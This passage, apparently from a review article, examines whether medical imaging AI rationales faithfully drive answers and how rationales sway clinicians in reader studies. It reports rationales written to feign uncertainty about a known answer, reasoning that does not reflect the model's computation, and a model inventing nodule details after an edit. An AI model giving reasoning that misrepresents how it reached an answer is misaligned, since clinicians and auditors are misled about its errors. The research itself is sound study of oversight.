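| Laterality (left or right) | 17.2% (29) | 47.4% (38) |

More than half of LLaVA-Med's eligible items involved presence or absence, which raises its overall score because edits to these items usually state the answer outright. After an edit from left to right, the model also has to compare the side in the text with the side in the question.

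Bhowal and colleagues describe laterality as the least followed detail in every condition, but their figures show that MedGemma followed edits to location and density even less often when prefix-forced. LLaVA-Med followed only five of 29 laterality edits, though this is a small sample. Failing to follow such edits would still be a worrying weakness in a report generator. A radiologist who corrects "left" to "right" in the rationale could reasonably expect the report to change, and an error of side can lead to a procedure on the wrong part of the body.

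GPT-4o-mini may also have misjudged some of the implied answers, and no clinician checked them. Such mistakes are easy to make on questions about left and right, because radiologists view a chest X-ray as if facing the patient, so the patient's left is on the right of the image.

### When the edit is false

Suppose an X-ray shows clear pleural spaces, the model's rationale correctly describes them as clear, and a researcher changes the rationale to "there is a small left effusion". If the model now reports an effusion, CoT-Mediate counts the answer as faithful. That is the right label for contextual faithfulness, since the text determined the answer. But the answer is wrong, and the model still had the X-ray showing clear pleural spaces in its input.

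The same danger exists without deliberate edits, because a model's own rationale can contain a false finding. A model that follows its text will repeat that finding, as Model A did. Under CoT-Mediate's scoring, a model would count as decoupled if it used the image to reject the false sentence, but also if it ignored its rationale altogether. A low mediation score can therefore mean either that the model is careful or that its rationale doesn't affect its answer.

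Bhowal and colleagues report that, in the evidence condition with the instruction to rely on the text, the edits lowered MedGemma's accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 71.8% to 47.6%, and LLaVA-Med's from 57.9% to 52.0%. MedGemma lost 172 of its 374 correct answers (46%) but corrected only 46 of its 147 wrong ones (31%). LLaVA-Med lost 32% of its correct answers and corrected 31% of its wrong ones. Neither model was less likely to change its answer after a false edit than after a true one.

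The researchers also replaced the image with a plain grey one. The share of answers that changed after an edit rose from 36.3% to 38.7% for LLaVA-Med and from 55.9% to 68.3% for MedGemma, so both models relied more on the edited text without the image. This suggests that the image's direct influence had kept some answers from changing, especially in MedGemma, which was also much better at reading the images.

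However, even with a grey image and an instruction to use only the text, MedGemma kept its baseline answer in 32% of cases and LLaVA-Med in 61%, so an answer that doesn't follow an edited rationale does not necessarily come from the image. The models may have relied on the wording of the question or on the unedited part of the rationale, or the edit may not have implied what GPT-4o-mini took it to imply.

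Bhowal and colleagues argue that high mediation lets a rationale support clinical accountability, because an auditor is then "reading the thing that produced the answer". That claim is too strong for these results, because the auditor would be reading only one cause of the answer and still wouldn't know what led the model to write the rationale. With prefix-forcing, the answer also failed to follow the edit in about a quarter of LLaVA-Med's eligible cases and more than a third of MedGemma's.

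### Rationales written around a known box

*Think Before You Locate* (Dukre, Kolli and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained with and without rationales, which CoT-Mediate did not do, and then altered the trained model's rationales. Its system, MedChain-R1, receives a sequence of medical images and a question, and answers with a bounding box. For example, it might have to find what changed between two CT scans or follow a structure from one slice to the next.

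The team generated 182,573 rationales in two stages. First, a medical model with 38 billion parameters drafted a description of the images. Then Qwen3.5, a general-purpose model with 397 billion parameters, received the images, the question, the draft and the correct box, and wrote the final rationale. The team instructed it to "behave as if you do not know the answer yet", to avoid mentioning that it had been given the box, and to include one or two self-reflection questions and corrections.

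These rationales were therefore conditioned on the answer but written as a search for it. One of the trained model's rationales reports a new nodule, mentions a difference in image settings as a possible explanation, and includes a reason to rule that out, which is that the surrounding structures look the same. This may be sound reasoning, but the expressed doubt, like the "wait" in DiagCoT's rationales, may only imitate the style the teacher was prompted to use.

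Dukre and colleagues acknowledge that the rationales explain a known answer and do not record how any model found it. They chose this method because a teacher without the box might write a fluent justification for the wrong region, and the student would learn to imitate it. One medical expert reviewed 2,000 of the rationales and accepted 1,965. The other 35 contained reasoning errors, although their boxes were correct.

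### A gain concentrated in two tasks

The team fine-tuned two copies of the four-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, one on boxes alone and one on rationales followed by boxes. They tested both on the 9,630 questions of MedSG-Bench, which covers eight tasks and ten types of imaging. Training on rationales raised mIoU from 71.4% to 75.0%, a gain of 3.56 points (95% CI 3.13 to 4.00). Excluding 164 test questions that shared an image or source series with the training data barely changed the result.

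The gain varied widely by task. The model improved by 16.1 points at finding changes between aligned images, 14.7 at finding changes between unaligned ones, and 6.5 at tracking objects. It got worse at three tasks: matching a region across different views (by 2.2 points), locating a patch cut from an image (2.5), and finding a region from a written description (3.2).

Dukre and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps most when the target is defined by a comparison between images. But matching a region across views also requires such a comparison, and they don't explain the loss on that task.

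The two change-finding tasks account for about 90% of the overall gain. The other six improved by about half a point on average. The model trained on boxes alone was unusually weak at finding changes. It scored about 67% on both tasks, whereas MedSeq-Grounder, an earlier model that also learned from boxes without rationales, scored 83% and 84%. If the box-only model had matched those scores, its overall mIoU would have been 74.9%, almost the same as with rationales.

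MedSeq-Grounder differs in its base model and training data, so this comparison doesn't prove that the gain is spurious. The two trained copies also differed in batch size, optimiser and the rule for choosing the final version, and the team trained each only once. In a separate experiment, further training on the rationales raised MedSeq-Grounder's score from 72.6% to 75.7%, but the team had no matching version trained further on boxes alone.

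A final round of GRPO rewarded the output format and the overlap between boxes, and neither reward depended on the content of the rationale. This round added only 0.37 points, improving object tracking by 3.1 points but lowering accuracy at recognising the same lesion or structure in a different image by 4.6.

### Skipping or swapping the rationale

Dukre and colleagues then ran two tests on the copy trained with rationales. In one, they started its output at the answer tag, so it had to give a box immediately. In the other, they inserted a rationale from one of the other tasks and let the model add the box. The table shows mIoU for these tests beside the ordinary results:

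| Task | Trained on boxes alone | Own rationale | Rationale skipped | Rationale from another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes, aligned images | 66.8% | 82.9% | 82.2% | 65.2% |
| Changes, unaligned images | 66.6% | 81.3% | 80.9% | 80.2% |
| Object tracking | 58.3% | 64.8% | 55.3% | 46.7% |
| Matching across types of scan | 80.8% | 83.4% | 81.4% | 65.8% |
| Recognising the same lesion or structure | 69.0% | 70.6% | 69.4% | 65.1% |
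| Matching across views | 56.2% | 54.0% | 49.7% | 39.6% |
| Locating a patch | 92.7% | 90.2% | 87.6% | 86.0% |
| Finding a described region | 72.9% | 69.7% | 66.4% | 56.9% |
| All questions | 71.4% | 75.0% | 72.0% | 62.8% |

Skipping the rationale lowered mIoU by 2.9 points overall, while replacing it with one from another task lowered it by 12.2. Dukre and colleagues take this as evidence that the reasoning "is not decorative".

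Performance fell only slightly when the model skipped the rationale, which shows that it can usually place the box without writing anything first. On the change-finding tasks, it kept nearly all of its large advantage over the box-only model, so it hardly needed to write a rationale to use whatever it had gained from training on them. Dukre and colleagues suggest that the rationales may have served mainly as a training signal that improved how the model represents images, as seems to have happened with MambaXray-PRB.

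Object tracking shows the opposite pattern. Without a rationale, the model scored 9.5 points lower and fell below the box-only model, so the written text probably helped it track objects.

For aligned images, skipping the rationale lowered the score by less than a point, but swapping it lowered the score by nearly 18. The larger fall shows that a wrong rationale can disrupt the answer, but not that the model normally relies on the right one. A model that can place the box using either the images alone or the rationale could behave this way. Removing a rationale that agrees with the images would have little effect, but one that conflicts with them could move the box away from the right place.

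Another possible explanation is that the substituted rationales were unlike anything in the model's training data. In training, every rationale belonged to the images and question before it. The model never saw a passage about tracking a lung from slice to slice followed by a request to find what changed between two scans. Dukre and colleagues warn that substituting rationales creates this kind of distribution shift, and that neither test proves the rationale faithfully records the model's computation. Skipping the rationale also creates a shift, because the model was trained always to write one first. The 2.9-point fall from skipping may therefore overstate the value of the rationale's content.

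The results for unaligned images add to the doubt. Swapping rationales lowered the score by only 1.1 points there, although the task is very similar to finding changes between aligned images. Perhaps some substitute rationales suited their new questions better than others, since a rationale about changes between aligned scans would fit a question about unaligned ones quite well. Dukre and colleagues do not report which task each substitute came from.

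A more informative test would use CoT-Mediate's central idea and change one detail in the rationale, such as "right upper lobe" to "left lower lobe", then check whether the box moved to the left lower lobe. The published test measures only how much accuracy fell, so it can't show whether the model followed the wrong text or was merely disrupted by it.

### From single answers to full reports

CoT-Mediate covers two small models and mostly yes-or-no questions, and MedChain-R1 predicts boxes, so neither shows how a full report would respond to an edit. No published study appears to have edited a report generator's free-text rationale and then scored the full report. Huang and colleagues, for example, measured how closely ARIVE's reasoning and reports agree, but reported no test in which they changed the reasoning.

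The closest study, *Closing the Perception–Report Gap in Chest CT Reporting through Autoregressive Finding Decisions* (Lee, Janizek and Hong, 2026), edits a checklist. Its generator learns to answer yes or no for 18 findings before it writes a report. It then writes a structured summary with the name and region of each finding and short phrases of evidence, followed by the findings and impression. The CT scan stays in the model's input throughout, so the model can still use the scan directly when it writes the report.

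To test whether the report depended on the generator's yes-or-no answers about findings, Lee and colleagues changed one answer at a time, kept the scan the same and let the generator continue. An automatic classifier then checked whether the report contained the edited finding. It did in 92% of cases after a change from no to yes, and in only 5.4% after a change from yes to no. Without any edits, the generator reported the finding in 97% of the cases in which it had answered yes.

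For these findings, the generator behaves much like Model A. The copying argument predicts this result, because the training answers came from the same human reports that the model was learning to write.

One example shows both the control this offers and its risk. The generator had correctly answered no for lung nodules and written that there were none. When the researchers changed the answer to yes, it wrote, "There are millimetric nonspecific nodules in both lungs." The edit supplied only the word "yes", and the model added a size and a location for nodules that were not in the reference report. A clinician could not tell this sentence from one about real nodules.

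Edits that correct the rationale can have an equally large effect. Lee and colleagues used an earlier version of the generator, which wrote the structured summary without the checklist. They corrected the summary to match the reference findings by deleting false entries and adding stock entries for missing ones. The report's F1 over the 18 findings rose from 0.540 to 0.959. A radiologist who corrected this summary before the model wrote its report could therefore expect most of the corrections to appear in the report.

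The team also tested the step from image to checklist by blacking out one sixth of the scan at a time. Hiding one of the lower sections removed 44% of the correctly reported hiatal hernias (where part of the stomach pushes up into the chest) from the reports, while rerunning the model on the unchanged scan removed none. In a published example, the checklist answer changed from yes to no and the hernia disappeared from the report. Together with the edits, these tests trace a finding from the image through the written answer to the report.

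A checklist is still much simpler than a rationale. It records that a nodule is present without giving a reason, so the edits test only the last step, from conclusion to report. It also omits side and extent. Of the findings that the reference report placed on one side, the generator described 51% as on both sides. The figures of 92% and 5.4% cover only the edited finding, so they don't show whether the rest of the report changed too.

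*SliceWorld* (2026) partly answers that last question for another CT report generator, but it edits internal numbers that represent lesions and leaves the written text unchanged. Setting these numbers to zero changed how the reports described lesions and rarely affected other findings. But clinicians can't read or correct these numbers, so the result doesn't show what a written rationale contributes.

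For a free-text rationale, a researcher could edit a sign instead of a conclusion. In a case without an effusion, she could change "the left costophrenic angle is sharp" to "the left costophrenic angle is blunted", delete everything after that sentence, and let the model finish the rationale and write the report. If an effusion appeared in both the rationale and the report, the sign would have influenced the diagnosis. She could then edit the diagnosis alone to test whether the report depends on it. If the model instead followed "blunted" with "no effusion", its diagnosis would not depend on the sign. Scoring the rest of the report, and repeating the test with a paraphrase, would show whether the findings for the heart, bones and tubes stayed the same.

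## Reader studies: what rationales do to clinicians' judgement

Researchers can edit a rationale and run the model again, but a radiologist at work has one image, one rationale and one report when she decides whether to sign. The rationale might help her notice that the report is wrong, or it might lead her to accept a wrong report that she would otherwise have questioned.

### Why average accuracy isn't enough

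A reader study compares clinicians' decisions with and without some form of help. To isolate the effect of a rationale, one group should receive the AI's advice alone and the other should receive the same advice with the rationale. The researchers then have to separate the cases in which the AI was right from those in which it was wrong.

Suppose doctors judge 100 X-rays for effusion, with advice from an AI system that is right about 80 of them:

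| | Correct with advice only | Correct with advice and rationale |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (80 cases) | 64 | 76 |
| AI wrong (20 cases) | 14 | 8 |
| All cases | 78 | 84 |

The rationale raises accuracy from 78% to 84%, but errors on wrong advice double from 6 to 12. Both changes happen because the doctors agree with the AI more often, in 88 cases instead of 70, without getting better at telling good advice from bad. A rationale that improved their judgement would raise the numbers in both of the first two rows.

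Whether the average rises depends on how often the AI is right. In this example, the rationale adds 15 percentage points to accuracy when the AI is right and subtracts 30 when it is wrong. If a is the share of right advice, the overall change in points is

15a − 30(1 − a) = 45a − 30

which is positive only when a is above two thirds. Two studies could therefore find the same effect on doctors and still disagree about the average, because one of them used more cases with wrong advice.

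### Accurate text beside a wrong finding

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, built this split into a study of chest X-rays. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays, and an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, for each X-ray. A quarter of the cases came with no explanation, a quarter with a heat map of the areas that most affected the prediction, a quarter with a written explanation, and a quarter with both. The AI was right 70% of the time.

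Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct, on a scale from 1 to 7, which let Kayser and colleagues distinguish a wrong finding from a wrong explanation. They treated correctness as separate from faithfulness, which they did not measure. The same model predicted the finding first and then wrote the explanation, so the explanation can't have determined the prediction, even if it influenced the doctors.

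Averaged over all cases, the four conditions did not differ significantly. When the AI was wrong, however, doctors with text alone were 6.2 points less accurate than those with heat maps and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. Compared with no explanation, text alone was most clearly harmful when the finding was wrong but the text was relatively accurate. A model might, for example, correctly describe a hazy area in the lung but give the wrong cause. In such cases, doctors were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than when they had no explanation.

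Text also made doctors less sensitive to poor explanations. When the AI was right but its explanation was relatively inaccurate, doctors given only text explanations did 5.7 to 6.6 points better than those given the other kinds, because they agreed with the AI anyway.

Text and heat maps worked best together. When the explanation's quality matched the advice's, the combination raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation, while text alone gave no improvement. Yet participants ranked text alone highest. They also thought the system with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both made the same predictions. Clinicians' approval of an explanation is therefore a poor predictor of how it affects their decisions.

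### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

The largest study of chain-of-thought explanations in radiology seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. They randomly assigned each radiologist to work alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

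Radiologists with the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those working alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those with the plain diagnosis (95% CI 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise and correct GPT-4's errors. Their own breakdown gives little support for this. It shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4:

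| GPT-4's output | Plain diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis right, explanation right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | 25.0% | 63.3% | no cases |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists followed it about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with the plain diagnosis. The reasoning seemed to protect them from GPT-4's errors only in comparison with the list of five diagnoses. Its advantage over the plain diagnosis came from cases where GPT-4 was right, and was largest when the diagnosis was right but the explanation was wrong. Radiologists followed 94% of those diagnoses, so they were probably not relying on a close check of the reasoning.

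GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, with 16 correct diagnoses out of 20 compared with 15. If radiologists follow a correct diagnosis about 90% of the time, one more correct diagnosis could add up to 4.5 points to their average accuracy, a large part of the 7.2. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for whether GPT-4's output was correct. But when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where the three outputs were all right or all wrong, radiologists' accuracy was 94.0% with the reasoning and 89.6% with the plain diagnosis, a difference that was not significant. They point out that this also removes the cases where the advice had the most influence.

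The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. The combination that misled Kayser's participants most, a wrong finding with accurate text, never occurred in Spitzer's step-by-step group. GPT-4 produced the explanations and diagnoses together, and the researchers left its errors as they were, so they did not control which combinations appeared. A report generator could easily produce the missing one, for example by correctly describing a blunted costophrenic angle but attributing it to fluid when the cause is an old scar.

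The participants and tasks also differed. Spitzer's radiologists had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience and wrote their own diagnoses, whereas Kayser's less specialised participants only had to agree or disagree with a suggested finding. Neither study varied these factors separately, so their importance is unknown.

### When evidence seems to support the answer

A newer study of skin disease found a similar pattern with citations instead of rationales. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions each. They then saw an AI system's answer with passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer, and could then change their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110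 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

Because every physician answered first without help, Chanda and colleagues could calculate two rates:

- adoption = switches to the AI's right answer / cases where the physician was wrong and the AI right
- resistance = right answers kept / cases where the physician was right and the AI wrong

Ideally, both would be 100%. Overall they were 64.3% and 64.6%, but they changed in opposite directions when a physician thought that at least one passage supported the AI's answer:

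| | No passage seemed supportive | At least one did |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption of right advice | 34.0% (17 of 50) | 76.9% (93 of 121) |
| Resistance to wrong advice | 92.0% (23 of 25) | 34.8% (8 of 23) |

Trusting a supported answer was sensible on average. The system was right 92.9% of the time on questions where most raters found a supportive passage, compared with 65.8% on the others. But in the few cases where a supported answer was wrong, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23.

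These are associations, because Chanda and colleagues did not assign support at random. A physician who already found the AI's answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it. The study also had no group that received answers without citations, so we can't attribute the rise in average accuracy to the citations. The system retrieved the passages before it answered, but the reader study did not test whether its answers depended on them.

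### Task, type of explanation and experience

Some explanations seem to help clinicians reject wrong advice. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Those who received heat maps with the AI's predictions had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on X-rays with and without lesions) of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for those who received predictions alone. Both groups detected 90.4% of the disease, so the gain apparently came from fewer false alarms. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) reports that, in the same experiments, experts with heat maps more often followed accurate predictions and overruled wrong ones.

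The task probably matters. When a heat map highlights a supposed lesion, a radiologist can look at that spot and decide whether anything is there. But Kayser's participants often had to decide what an abnormality was. A highlighted area at the base of a lung doesn't distinguish pneumonia from a partial collapse, and a confident sentence may persuade a clinician of one or the other too easily.

But visual explanations can mislead too. *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024) showed radiologists scores for individual image attributes, then added typical example images. More explanation improved their accuracy when the model was right, but the explanations could also convince them of a wrong prediction. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians,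 who rated a report combined with a bounding box best for understandability and completeness. Across all explanation types tested, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses.

Experience protects clinicians somewhat against wrong advice, though the best evidence comes from studies without written rationales. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists BI-RADS suggestions for 50 mammograms; 12 of the suggestions were wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI annotations, some of which marked normal vessels as aneurysms.

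| Readers | Mammograms rated correctly: right suggestion → wrong suggestion | Scans rated unremarkable: no AI → false AI finding |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% → 19.8% | 63.3% → 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% → 24.8% | 60.0% → 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% → 45.5% | 63.3% → 63.3% |

False findings had no measurable effect on the most experienced readers of brain scans, but wrong suggestions nearly halved the accuracy of the most experienced mammogram readers. Experience could therefore explain part of the difference between Kayser's results and Spitzer's, but wrong advice can still mislead experienced radiologists. These studies can't show whether a rationale would have made the wrong advice more or less persuasive.

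### The time it takes to check

Readers took longer when they were given an explanation. Kayser's participants spent an average of 36.0 seconds on an X-ray without an explanation, 39.6 with a heat map, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both. The one radiologist who reviewed ARIVE's reports took 18 seconds longer with the reasoning.

Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis*, instead report a large reduction in reporting time. Their study is especially relevant because it tested a report generator with chain-of-thought supervision. A language model produced the training rationales by rewriting 100,000 hospital reports in the style of radiologists thinking aloud. Two radiologists reported 10 cases without help, then with a list of the AI's findings, and finally with its full reasoning and a structured report. The average time for abnormal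 cases fell from about 5.5 minutes without help to 2.5 minutes with the full output, but it hardly changed for normal cases.

The saving probably has little to do with the rationale. In the last condition, the radiologists could copy and edit the AI's structured report, whereas without help they had to dictate their own. By then they had also read the same X-ray twice. A fair test would have given them the structured report both with and without the rationale.

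The radiologists agreed that the AI had not biased them towards wrong conclusions, and agreed more strongly when they had its reasoning. But a radiologist misled by the AI would not necessarily know it. Myronenko and colleagues did not compare the radiologists' accuracy when the AI was right with their accuracy when it was wrong, and 10 cases would have been too few to draw much of a conclusion.

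Longer rationales are harder for clinicians to check during a working day. Myronenko and colleagues penalised outputs shorter than 400 tokens during training, because the model had learned to skip normal observations once its list of findings was correct. They found that useful rationales ran to 600 or 700 tokens. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), conducted at a primary care clinic, withheld the AI's reasoning from doctors, largely because it was too long for them to review before seeing the patient. The researchers also doubted that showing the reasoning would improve diagnosis, since the confidence expressed in it was unrelated to accuracy.

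### Checking the image and checking the cause

A radiologist who reads that the left costophrenic angle is blunted can check the image. If the angle is sharp, she can reject the sentence. If it is blunted, she can consider whether fluid is the best explanation. A box on the image makes this check quicker, as with ARIVE's false report of an enlarged heart. The senior radiologists who rated the accuracy of CheXthought's rationales made the same kind of check.

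A radiologist can't tell from reading a rationale whether the costophrenic angle led the model to report an effusion. The four radiologists who checked Moll and colleagues' scores could rate whether explanations identified the right influence because the researchers had planted it, but in a hospital nobody knows what influenced the model.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* argues that an explanation can help users separate right outputs from wrong ones, and give clinicians evidence for their own decisions, even if it doesn't reveal how the model works. This is persuasive for a single report, because a pointer to the relevant part of the image is useful however it was produced. The argument is weaker when a radiologist corrects a sentence and expects the report to change, or when a hospital wants to predict which patients the system will get wrong.

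Even checking a rationale against the image works only if readers do it. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), general users, who were not clinicians, read chains of reasoning with planted errors. Those who agreed with the model and trusted it more detected fewer errors, and omitted steps were particularly easy to miss. Explanations that resemble clinical thinking may add to the problem. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of cancer staging, readers most trusted the explanations that matched clinical reasoning. With another type of explanation, they could verify individual lesions and find local errors but could not evaluate the staging logic.

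The studies by Kayser, Spitzer, Chanda and Myronenko all measured how people responded to explanations whose faithfulness was unknown. A future study could first edit the rationales of several report generators to measure how much each generator's reports depend on them. Radiologists could then work with each generator, correcting its rationales and predicting its mistakes on new patients. If faithful rationales have practical value beyond being accurate, radiologists should do better at these tasks with the more faithful generators.

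Developers have begun to describe this limit. Myronenko and colleagues wrote in 2025 that their model's reasoning traces "reveal why a conclusion was reached", but *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), which adapts the same training strategy to CT scans, presents its reasoning as a clinical explanation for review and does not assume that it reveals the model's internal computation.
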